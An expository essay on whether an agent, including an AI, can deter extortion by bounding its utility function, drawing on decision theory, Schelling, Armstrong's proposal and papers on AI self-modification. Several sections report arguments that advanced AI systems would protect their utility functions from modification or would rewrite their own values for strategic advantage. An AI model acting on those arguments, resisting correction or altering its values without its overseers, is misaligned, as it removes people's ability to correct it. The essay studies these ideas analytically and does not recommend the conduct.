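# Bounding One's Own Values to Deter Extortion, and Whether the Bound Would Last

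## What does it mean to bound one's values against extortion?

Bounding one's values is a proposed defence against extortion. An agent changes what it cares about so that losses (and in some versions gains) count only up to a fixed limit. It then minds a loss beyond the limit no more than a loss at the limit, so threatening it with the larger loss adds no pressure. The agent could be a person, a government or a machine able to rewrite its own code.

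The proposal addresses a weakness of agents whose values set no limit on how bad an outcome can be. A threatener can always threaten such an agent with something worse, which gives it a reason to concede more. Assessing the defence requires ideas from decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty, and from the theory of bargaining and deterrence.

### Utility functions, with and without limits

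A utility function gives a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. An agent usually cannot be sure which outcome an act will bring about, so it compares acts by their expected utility. To calculate this, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up the products. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

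The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, works through the standard illustration, in which a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a small nuisance and has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, which gives an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for carrying it, 8 for leaving it on a dry day and 2 for leaving it on a rainy one. The outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

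So the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes a choice, but most other transformations can. An agent that flattens part of its utility function therefore acquires different values, and will accept some gambles it used to reject and reject some it used to accept.

An unbounded utility function can rise or fall without limit as outcomes get better or worse. The simplest example is a linear count of lives saved, in which each further life adds as much as the one before. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an article on utilitarian ethics, compares Charity A, which saves one life for certain, with Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. B saves ten lives in expectation, so someone maximizing expected lives saved would give to B. They would also choose Charity C, with a 0.1%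 chance of saving 10,000, over A, and would keep preferring such gambles at ever smaller probabilities as long as the number of lives grew to match.

Suppose instead that saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000), which rises with every life saved but never reaches 1. Charity A is now worth about 0.0010, B about 0.0050 and C about 0.0009. The agent still prefers B to A, but it now prefers A to C, because saving a thousand lives already has a utility of 0.5, so saving ten thousand cannot be worth even twice as much.

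The value a person places on wealth can have diminishing returns without being bounded. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, which is why a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000 and a pauper should not. One function that fits his observation is the logarithm, which rises more slowly as wealth grows but eventually exceeds any given number, so it is unbounded.

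Decision theorists had a reason to want bounds long before anyone proposed them against extortion. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that diminishing marginal utility solves the problem when the prizes are dollars, but the infinity returns when the prizes are amounts of utility. Bounding utility removes the infinity in both versions.

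*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with first recognizing the need for a limit, in 1934. It also cites a 1970 theorem by Kenneth Arrow that any utility function meeting the conditions of expected utility theory must be bounded above and below. This result depends on which conditions one imposes, since an unbounded function satisfies the best-known axioms, those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, as long as every gamble has only finitely many outcomes.

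Bounding one's values has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects is at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unpleasant. On a reckless theory, such as one that values lives linearly, an agent should give up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous. On a timid theory, such as one on which the value of lives levels off, an agent may pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

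That levelling curve has a ceiling, a value it never rises above. A floor is a value that a curve never falls below. An agent can have one without the other. For example, it might value every further gain in full but stop caring about further losses beyond some point. The St Petersburg game pays ever larger prizes, so a ceiling deals with it. Extortion works through losses, so the floor matters more here.

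An agent can bound its values with a hard floor or a curved one. Let U be the agent's current utility function and V the one it might adopt. With a hard floor, V equals U down to some level and stays constant below it, so the agent is indifferent between a disaster at the floor and anything worse. With a curved floor, V keeps falling as U falls, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The agent then still always prefers less harm to more, but it will give up very little to reduce harm that is already extreme.

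### Threats, warnings and trades

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defined a threat as a declaration that, if a certain situation arises, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do at that point. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot him is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, he is giving what Schelling suggested calling a "warning," because he would want to call them anyway. A warning gives the listener true information about the speaker's incentives, and both sides may be better off for it.

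Schelling observed in an earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining*, that a threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it, but does have an incentive to commit himself to carrying it out, because a threat that works never has to be fulfilled. The threat therefore depends on this commitment. For example, a driver who wants the right of way can speed up until he is unable to stop, and the other driver will yield if he sees this.

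An extortion threat is a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would have no reason to do except to extract a concession. This is narrower than a threat in Schelling's sense, which also covers a country promising massive retaliation against a small attack. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob were not there to extort, she would never press it.

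Extortion can have the same logical form as trade. A robber proposes "pay and I leave you unharmed, refuse and I hurt you", and a travel agent proposes "pay and you get a holiday, refuse and you get none". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out the usual way to separate them, which is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with what would have happened without the proposal. The robber's victim would normally have kept her purse and her health, so the robber's worse outcome leaves her below that baseline. The travel agent's customer would normally have had no free holiday, so the agent's worse outcome leaves him no worse off. Philosophers disagree about how to fix the baseline, which makes it harder to write down a policy against threats.

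Trade and extortion also differ in what a party must do when it succeeds. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of Schelling's book, notes that a successful promise has to be kept, whereas a successful threat is never carried out. A trader who offers goods worth 1,000 must hand them over to collect the price, while an extortionist who collects only has to refrain from the harm. An extortionist can therefore threaten more harm than anyone could provide in benefits, as long as its target believes the threat.

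### A threat and an accident

One numerical example is enough for the whole argument. An agent, the target, is at 0 on a linear, unbounded scale U. The units can be anything, such as lives or dollars, as long as each one matters equally to the target.

A second agent, the threatener, can destroy 1,000 units. Making the threat costs it 10, and if the target refuses to pay, it carries out the threat with probability 0.5. Refusing therefore has an expected utility of −500 for the target, so the target will pay any demand below 500. If a unit is worth as much to the threatener as to the target, the threatener makes a profit of 390 by demanding 400.

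Separately, there is a 1% chance that a natural accident will destroy 1,000 units. The target can buy insurance that removes this risk for 2. Its expected loss without insurance is 10, so it buys the insurance.

| Danger | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, after a refusal | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | Pays any demand up to 500 |
| Accident, if uninsured | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | Buys insurance for 2 |

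The example assumes a probability of 0.5 instead of explaining how threateners make themselves believed. According to *Credible Threats* (2025), Schelling's treatment and a later formal version of it also assume that the threatener can commit to the threat, whereas the 2025 paper derives that ability from anger and frustration. The example also treats the threat as a single event. A victim who pays may attract more extortionists, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, and the true cost of paying is then larger than the sum demanded.

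The target is exploitable because a threatener can make up for low credibility with a larger threat. Suppose the threatener is much less convincing and would carry out its threat only once in 2,000 refusals. If it can destroy 1,000,000 units, the expected loss is again 500 and the target will again pay up to 500. Schelling remarked that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. This gives little protection to an agent with linear values, because its disbelief has to grow at least as fast as the threat does.

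The example includes an accident because U counts a thousand units lost to lightning exactly as much as a thousand lost to an extortionist. A floor that makes the threat ineffective may therefore also lead the target to conclude that insurance is a waste of money.

### Three responses

The target can simply concede. It loses whatever the threatener demands, at most 500, and the threatener has every reason to come back.

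The target can keep U as it is and commit to never conceding to extortion threats. If the threatener knows about this policy and believes it, it expects to lose 10 by making a threat and gain nothing, so a sensible threatener makes no threat and the target stays at 0. If the threatener threatens anyway, the target refuses and takes its expected loss of 500. Timing matters a great deal, and Schelling advised showing obstinacy before the other side has bound itself, because "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the committed threat arrives. The United States is trying something like this with its public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists.

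Alternatively, the target can change its values. Schelling also listed this possibility in general terms, writing that the threatened party might alter its own incentives, or misrepresent them, until the threatener gave up. Bounding is one such alteration. The target replaces U with a V that has a floor, which shrinks the counted harm, meaning the part of the threatened 1,000 that V registers as a loss. A target that has only committed itself to refusing still wishes, by its own values, that it could pay, whereas a target with a suitable floor prefers to refuse.

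Another way to change one's values against threats is to adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal of no real importance, in the hope that threateners will target it instead of what the agent cares about. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* acknowledges that the agent can still lose resources to extortion, although carrying out a threat would no longer damage the original goal. The essay also suggests that the approach is more realistic for advanced AI systems than for humans, who probably could not deliberately change their utility functions in this way.

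An agent self-modifies when it changes its own values, decision rule or code, or chooses the successor that replaces it. An agent is reflectively stable with respect to some feature if, when free to redesign itself, it would choose only designs that keep that feature. Reflective consistency is weaker, because the agent accepts keeping its design but may also accept a different one. For example, an agent that takes any option it rates as good enough would approve a copy of itself as its successor. It might also approve a successor that always looks for the best option, so it is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

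Even a target devoted to U could have a reason to replace it with a version that has a floor, if other agents look at its values before deciding whom to threaten. Agents would otherwise seem likely to keep their values. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want people killed and knows what he would do after taking it. By the same reasoning, the target should keep U. But the pill matters only through what Gandhi himself would do, while a floor might also change what other agents do to the target.

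Whether bounding is a good defence then depends on three questions. Would the target, judging by U, choose to replace U with V? If it did, would it still have the bound after redesigning itself many times? And would it have done better to keep U and refuse to pay?

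## Which bound would deter threats, and what would it cost?

Whether the target should give itself a floor depends partly on how low the floor is. In *Change utility, reduce extortion*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to place one. He considered a friendly AI, one that pursues what is good for people, with an unbounded utility function U. A hostile AI could threaten it with unlimited harm unless it cooperated. Armstrong thought a full solution to extortion was a long way off and offered this as a crude way to limit the damage.

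### A floor below anything natural

The first step is to find a level, z, that U would almost never fall below unless some agent deliberately pushed it there. Accidents, incompetence and indifference should all leave U above z. An AI that aims to minimize U should also be very unlikely. The friendly AI then replaces U with V = max(U, z), which has a hard floor at z.

Almost nothing except extortion would take the agent below z, so its new values differ from the old ones only in circumstances it should rarely encounter. If it does end up below z, it still wants to get back above z, but it is indifferent to any improvement that stops short of z.

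Armstrong claims that the change gives the hostile AI less leverage, because threatening to push U below z adds no pressure, and reduces the damage if the AI carries out its threat, because it has no reason to go below z. He acknowledges that extortion remains possible, since a threatener can still threaten any loss between the agent's present position and z.

The claim about damage also assumes that destroying more than it takes to reach z leaves the threatener worse off. With a hard floor, the threatener gains nothing from the extra destruction, but if it also loses nothing, it has no reason to stop at z. The assumption is plausible in many cases. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, larger threats have greater downsides for the threatener, which has to weigh them against the extra pressure and will not necessarily choose the largest threat available. Below z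 there is no extra pressure to gain, so any extra downside is enough to make it stop.

Armstrong also gives a second version of V for readers who object to the flat stretch below z. It restores the correct ranking of outcomes below the floor and gives the threatener a specific level to aim for, just below z. Suppose the floor is at −200. One such function follows U down to −201, jumps back up to −200 for anything lower, and then declines ever more slowly towards −201 without reaching it. The agent now ranks a loss of 201 as the worst possible outcome, so a threatener that wants the most leverage will threaten exactly that loss. Among losses greater than 201, the agent prefers smaller ones to larger ones.

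The drawback is that the agent would rather lose 202 units than 201, so if it had lost 201, it would destroy another unit itself. Armstrong admits that the function is "weird" around z, but argues that the friendly AI would not want to be there and would almost certainly not get there by accident. However, a threatener might take it there on purpose. A curved floor avoids this problem, but it always leaves the threatener a slight reason to destroy more.

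*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, points out that if an AI is not immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is the lowest point of its utility function. If that function accurately states what people value, the lowest point is the worst thing that could happen to them. A hard floor would reduce this danger by making everything below z count as equally bad, so that no single outcome is the lowest point. Armstrong's second version does have a lowest point, but it is only slightly worse than z.

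It is hard to know where to set the floor z, because that requires estimating the probability of extreme events with few or no precedents. An asteroid could kill everyone, so a level that natural events almost never reach presumably lies below human extinction. If natural disasters can take U well below z, the agent will make no effort to prevent the part of the disaster that lies below z.

### How deep the floor should be in the example

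In the running example, the natural accident has a probability of 1%, too high to disregard under Armstrong's rule. The rule therefore puts the floor below −1,000, say at −1,100. The target still pays up to 500 and still buys insurance.

This deep floor does help against larger threats. Suppose a threatener could destroy 1,000,000 units and would follow through after half of all refusals. It could extract 500,000 from a target with no floor, but only 550 from this one. An equally destructive threatener that would follow through only once in 2,000 refusals could extract at most 0.55 from this target. That is less than the 10 it would have to give up to make the threat, so it has no reason to make one.

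In this example, the target gives up nothing by adopting a floor placed by Armstrong's rule, and the floor stops threateners from making up for low credibility with larger threats. Stopping a credible threat to destroy 1,000 units requires a higher floor, at a level that accidents also reach.

Let B be the depth of the floor, so that V never falls below −B. If B is at most 1,000, refusing to pay means a counted loss of B with probability 0.5, so the target pays at most 0.5 × B. Making the threat costs 10, so the threatener profits only if 0.5 × B is more than 10. Threats therefore stop only if B is at most 20.

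The insurance costs 2 and removes a 1% chance of a counted loss of B. The target buys it only if 0.01 × B is more than 2, that is, if B is above 200. No floor in this example both deters the threatener and keeps the target insured.

The choice between floors depends on how common threats are. Let t be the chance that a threatener appears who, if a threat is profitable, demands the most that the target will pay. The target uses its old values, U, to choose its new ones, so the table gives expected losses judged by U.

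| Depth of floor | Most the target pays | Threatener's profit | Does the target buy insurance? | Expected loss, judged by U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 500 | 490 | Yes | 2 + 500t |
| Just over 200 | 100 | 90 | Yes | 2 + 100t |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | No | 10 + 50t |
| 20 or less | At most 10 | None | No | 10 |

A floor between 20 and 200 is never the best choice, because the target has given up its insurance and still has to pay threateners. Among floors deeper than 200, the shallowest is best because it gives the lowest payment. This leaves a floor just over 200 and a floor of 20 or less. The floor of 20 or less is better only when 2 + 100t is more than 10, that is, when t exceeds 8%.

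If t is 1%, the target expects to lose 7 with no floor, 3 with a floor just over 200 and 10 with a floor of 20, so the floor of 20 is worse than no floor. At 5%, the expected losses are 27, 7 and 10. At 20%, they are 102, 22 and 10, so the floor of 20 is the best of the three. If every threatener believed the target's commitment to refuse, the target would lose only the 2 it spends on insurance.

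A threatener that pays c to make a threat and follows through with probability p gains nothing from it when B is at most c/p. A target that can pay k to remove an accident of probability q does so when B is above k/q. One floor can deter the threat and preserve the insurance if k/q is less than c/p. In the example, k/q is 200 and c/p is 20, so no floor does both. If making the threat cost 150 instead of 10, c/p would be 300, and a floor of 250 would do both. The same floor would also work if the threat still cost 10 but the threatener followed through less than 4% of the time.

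A moderately deep floor is therefore good protection against threats that take many resources to make or are hard to believe. Credible threats that take few resources require a very shallow floor. If the threatener were certain to follow through, the floor could be no deeper than 10 to deter the threat. If making the threat took no resources, no floor would deter it unless the target stopped caring about losses. A floor too deep to deter a threat only reduces how much the target gives up.

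### What the arithmetic assumes

These figures assume that the threatener knows about the floor. Suppose it mistakes a target with a floor of 20 for one with no floor, and demands 400. The target refuses, because its expected loss from refusing is only 10 under V. The threatener then destroys 1,000 units half the time, so the target's expected loss under U is 500. The floor reduces threats only if threateners know about it, but it makes the target refuse either way.

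The figures also measure each danger from 0. A target that had already paid a threatener 100 would be only 100 units above a floor set 200 below that starting point, so it would value the insurance at 1 and would not buy it. Repeated threats would make this worse, since each payment would bring the target closer to a level below which it stops protecting itself.

Threateners might also punish agents for changing their values. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that any change that makes threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to do this, to discourage others from making the change. The punishment would target the agent's original values, since the agent uses those to decide whether to change. In the example, a floor just over 200 reduces the threatener's profit from 490 to 90, so the threatener would benefit from preventing the change. But the threat to punish is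 itself an extortion threat, and the threatener would have to make it credible and spend resources on it too.

The essay recommends surrogate goals partly because they can leave the threatener's profit unchanged. It mentions Armstrong's cut-off as a related idea but doesn't settle how the two compare. In the example, a target with a surrogate goal could still pay up to 500 but would keep its real units, whereas a target with a floor just over 200 would pay at most 100 but could still lose 1,000 real units.

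### Why the target stops insuring

A floor makes the target less willing to pay a threatener because the loss it would avoid now counts for less. For the same reason, the target is less willing to buy insurance. Economists have studied a similar effect in people who can lose only a limited amount of money.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that might cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 like one that makes him liable for $30,000. If he bought full insurance, seven-tenths of his premium would cover the $70,000 he would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral person in this position never buys insurance at a fair price, meaning one equal to the expected payout. A risk-averse person buys none if his assets are below a critical level and full coverage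 if they are above it.

The target with a floor of 200 is in much the same position. Removing a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units is worth 10 by U but only 2 by V, because V counts the loss as 200. The target would therefore turn down insurance priced at just over 2, even though by U it is worth nearly five times that.

The effect also occurs outside insurance. Shavell found that, if injurers must pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care at all, and those with more assets take more care. Injurers who couldn't pay for all the harm may also take on activities that they should avoid. For example, a utility with assets of a hundred million dollars might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The losses beyond the injurer's assets fall on other people, whereas if an agent gives itself a floor, the losses below it fall on whatever the agent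 used to care about.

Sinn (1982), in *Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance*, studied people whom the state guarantees a minimum standard of living. Such a person's utility, as a function of the wealth he would have without the guarantee, is flat below the minimum and rises above it, as V does. Because of this kink, someone who dislikes risk may behave as if he liked it and may turn down insurance even at a fair price. Sinn found that the lower the guaranteed minimum is, the more likely the person is to insure, which fits the result that a deeper floor distorts the target's choices less.

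Suppose a target with a floor of 200 must choose between a certain loss of 150 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Under V, the certain loss has a utility of −150 and the gamble has an expected utility of −100, so the target gambles. By its original values, it has accepted an expected loss of 500 to avoid a loss of 150. The same willingness to gamble makes it refuse a threatener's demand for 150.

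Sinn also showed that people with such a guarantee never choose a low degree of coverage when the possible loss would take them below the minimum. The first part of any payout benefits only those who would otherwise have borne the loss. Similarly, a policy that repaid the target 500 of its 1,000 lost units would leave it at −500, still below a floor of 200, so the target would pay nothing for it.

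Sinn cites doctors in California as a possible real case. In the early 1970s, courts began awarding much larger sums for injuries, malpractice insurance premiums rose accordingly, and many doctors dropped their coverage. Sinn argues that they would not have dropped it if their utility curves had had no flat part. This is one anecdote, and he did not test it against other explanations, but it is some evidence that a limit on losses can change what people do about serious risks.

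### Threats against gains

Armstrong's floor leaves U unlimited at the top. One reader replied that a hostile AI could therefore threaten to stop U from rising above some value, instead of threatening unlimited harm. An agent that expects unlimited gains might find losing them as bad as any punishment, so the reader suggested adding a ceiling to V as well.

Armstrong answered that "we would like an infinite carrot", and that cutting off U at the top would almost guarantee that utility never got any higher. He treated the two limits differently because the friendly AI should almost never be below the floor, whereas its whole purpose is to reach high values of U, so a ceiling would affect the choices that matter most.

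How well a ceiling deters extortion depends on whether the threatened gains are unlikely or already in hand. Suppose the target is at 0 and has a 1% chance of gaining 1,000,000 units, and a threatener will remove that chance with probability 0.5 if the target refuses to pay. By U the chance is worth 10,000, so the target will pay up to 5,000 to protect it. With a ceiling of 200, the chance is worth only 2 and the target will pay only about 1, so the threat is almost useless. But the target would also now sell the chance to anyone for a certain gain of 3, which is the kind of trade Armstrong was worried about.

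Suppose instead that the target already has 1,000 units, and the threatener can destroy all of them. Without a ceiling, the target pays up to 500, as before. With a ceiling of 200, it pays up to 900. Paying 900 leaves it with 100 units, which V values at 100. Refusing is worth the same, because it gives the target an even chance of keeping everything, which V values at 200, or losing everything, which V values at 0. The target places no extra value on the 800 units above its ceiling, so even a weak threat would be enough to get them. Unlike a floor, which makes the target more willing to gamble on refusing, a ceiling makes it cautious and so more willing to pay.

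Another reply to Armstrong was that the hostile AI could let the friendly AI's utility rise very high and then threaten to take it away. This would have the same effect as an arbitrarily large punishment, despite the floor on the utility function. In the example, a target whose floor is 20 units below 0 grows from 0 to 10,000 and then has 10,020 counted units to lose. If a threatener can destroy them all, the target will give up as much as 5,010 units to prevent this. The floor deterred threats only while the target was at 0.

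The target could try to solve this by raising the floor as it grows, so that it never counts a loss as more than 20 units from its current level. But then the value it gives an outcome would depend on its starting point, so it would no longer have a single utility function over outcomes. It would also be indifferent between losing 20 units and losing 10,000.

The reply about letting the agent grow rich noted that a high utility might also put the friendly AI in a better position to resist threats, since growth often brings the means of defence. Alternatively, the friendly AI might predict the threat and stop growing just before the level where it expected the threat. The reply compared this to loss aversion, the human tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

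According to another comment on *Change utility, reduce extortion*, the agent would not need to change its values. It could decline to grow past the dangerous level until it was sure that the hostile AI could not interfere. It would then be as safe as an agent whose ceiling had removed its wish to grow, but unlike that agent, it would have a reason to start growing again once the danger had passed.

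Staying small could mean giving up a lot if the danger lasted a long time. An agent might give up less by growing only in ways that are no use to a threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests accumulating knowledge instead of money, and *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives the example of a man whose only asset is a doctorate. Someone with a button that would erase it could do him great harm but could not extort him, because he has nothing she wants. However, an agent that can do useful work for a threatener always has something to offer, even if it owns nothing.

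Staying small also does nothing about the original threat, which works on a target that is still at 0.

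## When would an agent choose to change its own values?

An agent deciding whether to adopt a floor must use its present values to decide. In the running example, the target switches from U to V only if it expects switching to produce more U than keeping U would. Most changes of values fail this test, but a floor can pass it because adopting one may affect what threateners do.

### Why agents normally refuse

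The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he reasons, as in the example of Gandhi's pill, that a system does best according to its current utility function if its future versions keep maximizing it.

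Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. In one version of their model, an agent at each step chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step, then receives an observation. Its choices depend on how it values the future, and the paper compares three kinds of agent that differ in this respect.

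A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest score. For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens, and then stop trying to win. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function but does not foresee that new values would change what it does. It is therefore indifferent to changing its values and might do so by accident.

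A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees that, if it changes that function, its later self will act on the new one. If the chess program were realistic, it would leave the bug alone, because a version of itself that was content with any position would win fewer games. A realistic agent with utility function u values a change to a new policy π′ at E[u + γW(π′)], where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and W(π′) is the future utility, still measured by u, that the agent will get by following π′. If π′ would do worse than the best policy after at least one possible observation, the change lowers this expected value and the agent rejects it.

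Everitt and colleagues apply this reasoning at every step and prove that a realistic agent makes a change only if it loses nothing by its original u. An earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict improvement. The paper also cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's rule that a self-rewriting program may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful by the current one.

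A hedonistic target would judge a floor by V. It would prefer a floor at 0, even if nobody were threatening it, because then no loss would count. A realistic target would judge the floor by U, so it would accept one only if some gain in U made up for the insurance it would stop buying.

The theorem rules out such a gain by assumption. What the agent observes may depend on its acts but not on its utility function, a condition that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. They regard it as mainly technical, and as reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A threatener that inspects the target's values before deciding whether to threaten breaks this condition. (The theorem also confines the utility of each step to between 0 and 1, so it does not strictly cover a target whose losses have no limit.)

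The table shows how much the expected losses, measured by U, depend on this assumption. As before, t is the chance that a threatener appears, and the threatener demands the most it thinks the target will pay.

| Target's floor | Threatener sees the floor | Threatener assumes there is no floor |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2 + 500t | 2 + 500t |
| Just over 200 | 2 + 100t | 2 + 500t |
| 20 or less | 10 | 10 + 500t |

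If the threatener cannot see the floor, adopting one never does better than U, and a floor of 20 does worse because the target has also given up its insurance. If the threatener can see the floor, a floor just over 200 always does better than having none, and a floor of 20 does better when t is above 1.6%.

### Values that other agents can see

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his rule, all of which arise because an agent stores its utility function somewhere in the physical world. In one, the agent's utility function refers to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored function equals zero. In another, the function takes so much memory to store that the agent would gain by deleting the parts it did not expect to use.

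The remaining exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, concerns conflict. An agent might add a term to its utility function that rewards retribution against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and then show the new function to its opponent. If the opponent believes the function is real, it expects retaliation and may hold back.

A taste for retribution makes the threatener less likely to follow through, because doing the harm would bring retaliation. If fear of retaliation cut the probability of following through from 0.5 to 0.01, the target would pay at most 10, which is what the threat costs to make. A floor instead lowers the payment by reducing the harm the target counts, without changing the probability.

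Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, built a general account on the conflict exception. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the strong orthogonality thesis holds that, in any environment, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They argue that an AGI would usually change its utility function only under three conditions:

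- The AGI expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
- It cares about how other agents will interact with it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

An AGI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would therefore have little reason to change its values. Requiring an expected gain by the old utility function is the same as testing the change by the agent's original values, and Miller and colleagues regard this condition as probably necessary and sufficient. The other conditions explain where the gain can come from.

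Even strange changes can pass the test. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies visibly changes its values so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which gives the world more paperclips, as the maximizer originally wanted.

They also answer an objection. Suppose behaviour π is best by U, and behaviour π′ is best by V. Then π′ cannot do better than π by U, so why wouldn't an agent that wanted the benefits of π′ just adopt that behaviour and keep U? They answer that changing U can itself be part of the best behaviour. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts the values he wants.

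The villain in this example wants the values themselves to change. An ordinary extortionist cares only whether the target will pay, and a target that kept U but was certain to refuse would deter it just as well. So a floor helps more than a change of behaviour only if the threatener can check the target's values more easily than its resolve to refuse, or if the target could not otherwise bring itself to refuse.

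### Blackmail and Pascal's mugging

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could publicly change its utility function so that giving in to blackmail was itself very bad by its own values. If potential blackmailers believed it would never give in, they "would likely leave the AGI alone". Miller and colleagues do not propose a floor against blackmail.

In the running example, suppose the target keeps U but adds a penalty of 500 for giving in. Its expected loss is 500 if it refuses and d + 500 if it pays any sum d, so it never pays. It still buys insurance, because it counts losses from accidents in full. If threateners can see the penalty, the target loses only the 2 it spends on insurance, which is less than it would lose with any floor.

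However, a fixed penalty for paying is not enough when U has no limit. A threatener that could destroy 1,000,000 units, and would do so after half of all refusals, could still extort up to 499,500 from this target. The penalty would have to grow with the threat, or the target could combine it with a deep floor. With a floor of −1,100 and a penalty of 1,100, refusing never counts as worse than −1,100 and paying always does, so the target refuses every threat while keeping its insurance.

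The penalty requires a definition of blackmail, which Miller and colleagues admit is hard to give. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, and one has altered its values so that it will not accept less than $80, this seems close to blackmail. But the other agent might reasonably insist on $50, and a barista will not hand over a $3.95 latte until the customer pays. An AGI might also want to stay willing to bribe some of its enemies. A floor does not require a definition of blackmail because it depends only on how bad the outcome is, but for the same reason it cannot treat extortion and accidents differently.

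Pascal's mugging is an attempt to extract something by threatening an enormous harm that the target thinks is extremely unlikely. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent who tells a paperclip maximizer that he controls an infinite universe and will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. They say the maximizer would comply even if it thought the probability that he was telling the truth was as low as 10⁻¹².

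The paper lists three changes that might protect the AGI from muggers. It could stop getting much "direct negative utility" from giving in. This looks like a slip, because an agent that minded giving in less would be easier to mug. It could enjoy taking revenge on muggers, although it might then have a reason to go looking for them. Or it could stop caring about the unlikely disasters that muggers threaten. If it ignored every unlikely disaster, it would also ignore asteroids, and if it ignored only the ones that muggers threaten, it would need a definition of mugging.

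A deep floor, such as the one at 1,100, deals with this case more simply, because the counted loss stops growing with the threat.

Miller and colleagues argue from plausible cases and do not prove any of this. They have no model of how blackmailers choose their victims. They acknowledge that an AGI with changed values will sometimes act worse by the standard of its old ones, but they do not estimate how much worse. The penalty and the floor differ mainly in how much worse they make the AGI act by that standard.

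### What game theory proves about distorted preferences

Economists have studied when a player gains by having preferences that differ from its real interests. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) give each player a true payoff and a perceived payoff, equal to the true payoff plus a bias. Each player acts on its perceived payoff, but its true payoff determines how well it does. If the true payoff is U and the perceived payoff is V, this is the test by original values.

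They prove that in almost every game they consider, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias leaves a player better off if its opponent can see it. A small bias moves the player's own behaviour slightly away from the best response to its opponent, but this barely lowers its payoff because payoffs are nearly flat around their maximum. The opponent also changes its behaviour in response to the bias, and that change generally has a larger effect on the player's payoff. So a small enough bias in the right direction produces a net gain.

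In one of their examples, player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 a number y, and player 1's true payoff is (a − by − x)x. With a = 12 and b = 0.5, two unbiased players each choose 4.8 and get 23.04. Suppose player 1 overestimates the return to its own action and acts as if a were 12.6. If player 2 knows this, player 1 chooses 5.12, player 2 lowers its choice to 4.72, and player 1's true payoff rises to 23.14. If player 2 doesn't know, it stays at 4.8, and player 1 chooses 5.1 and gets 22.95, which is less than it would get without the bias.

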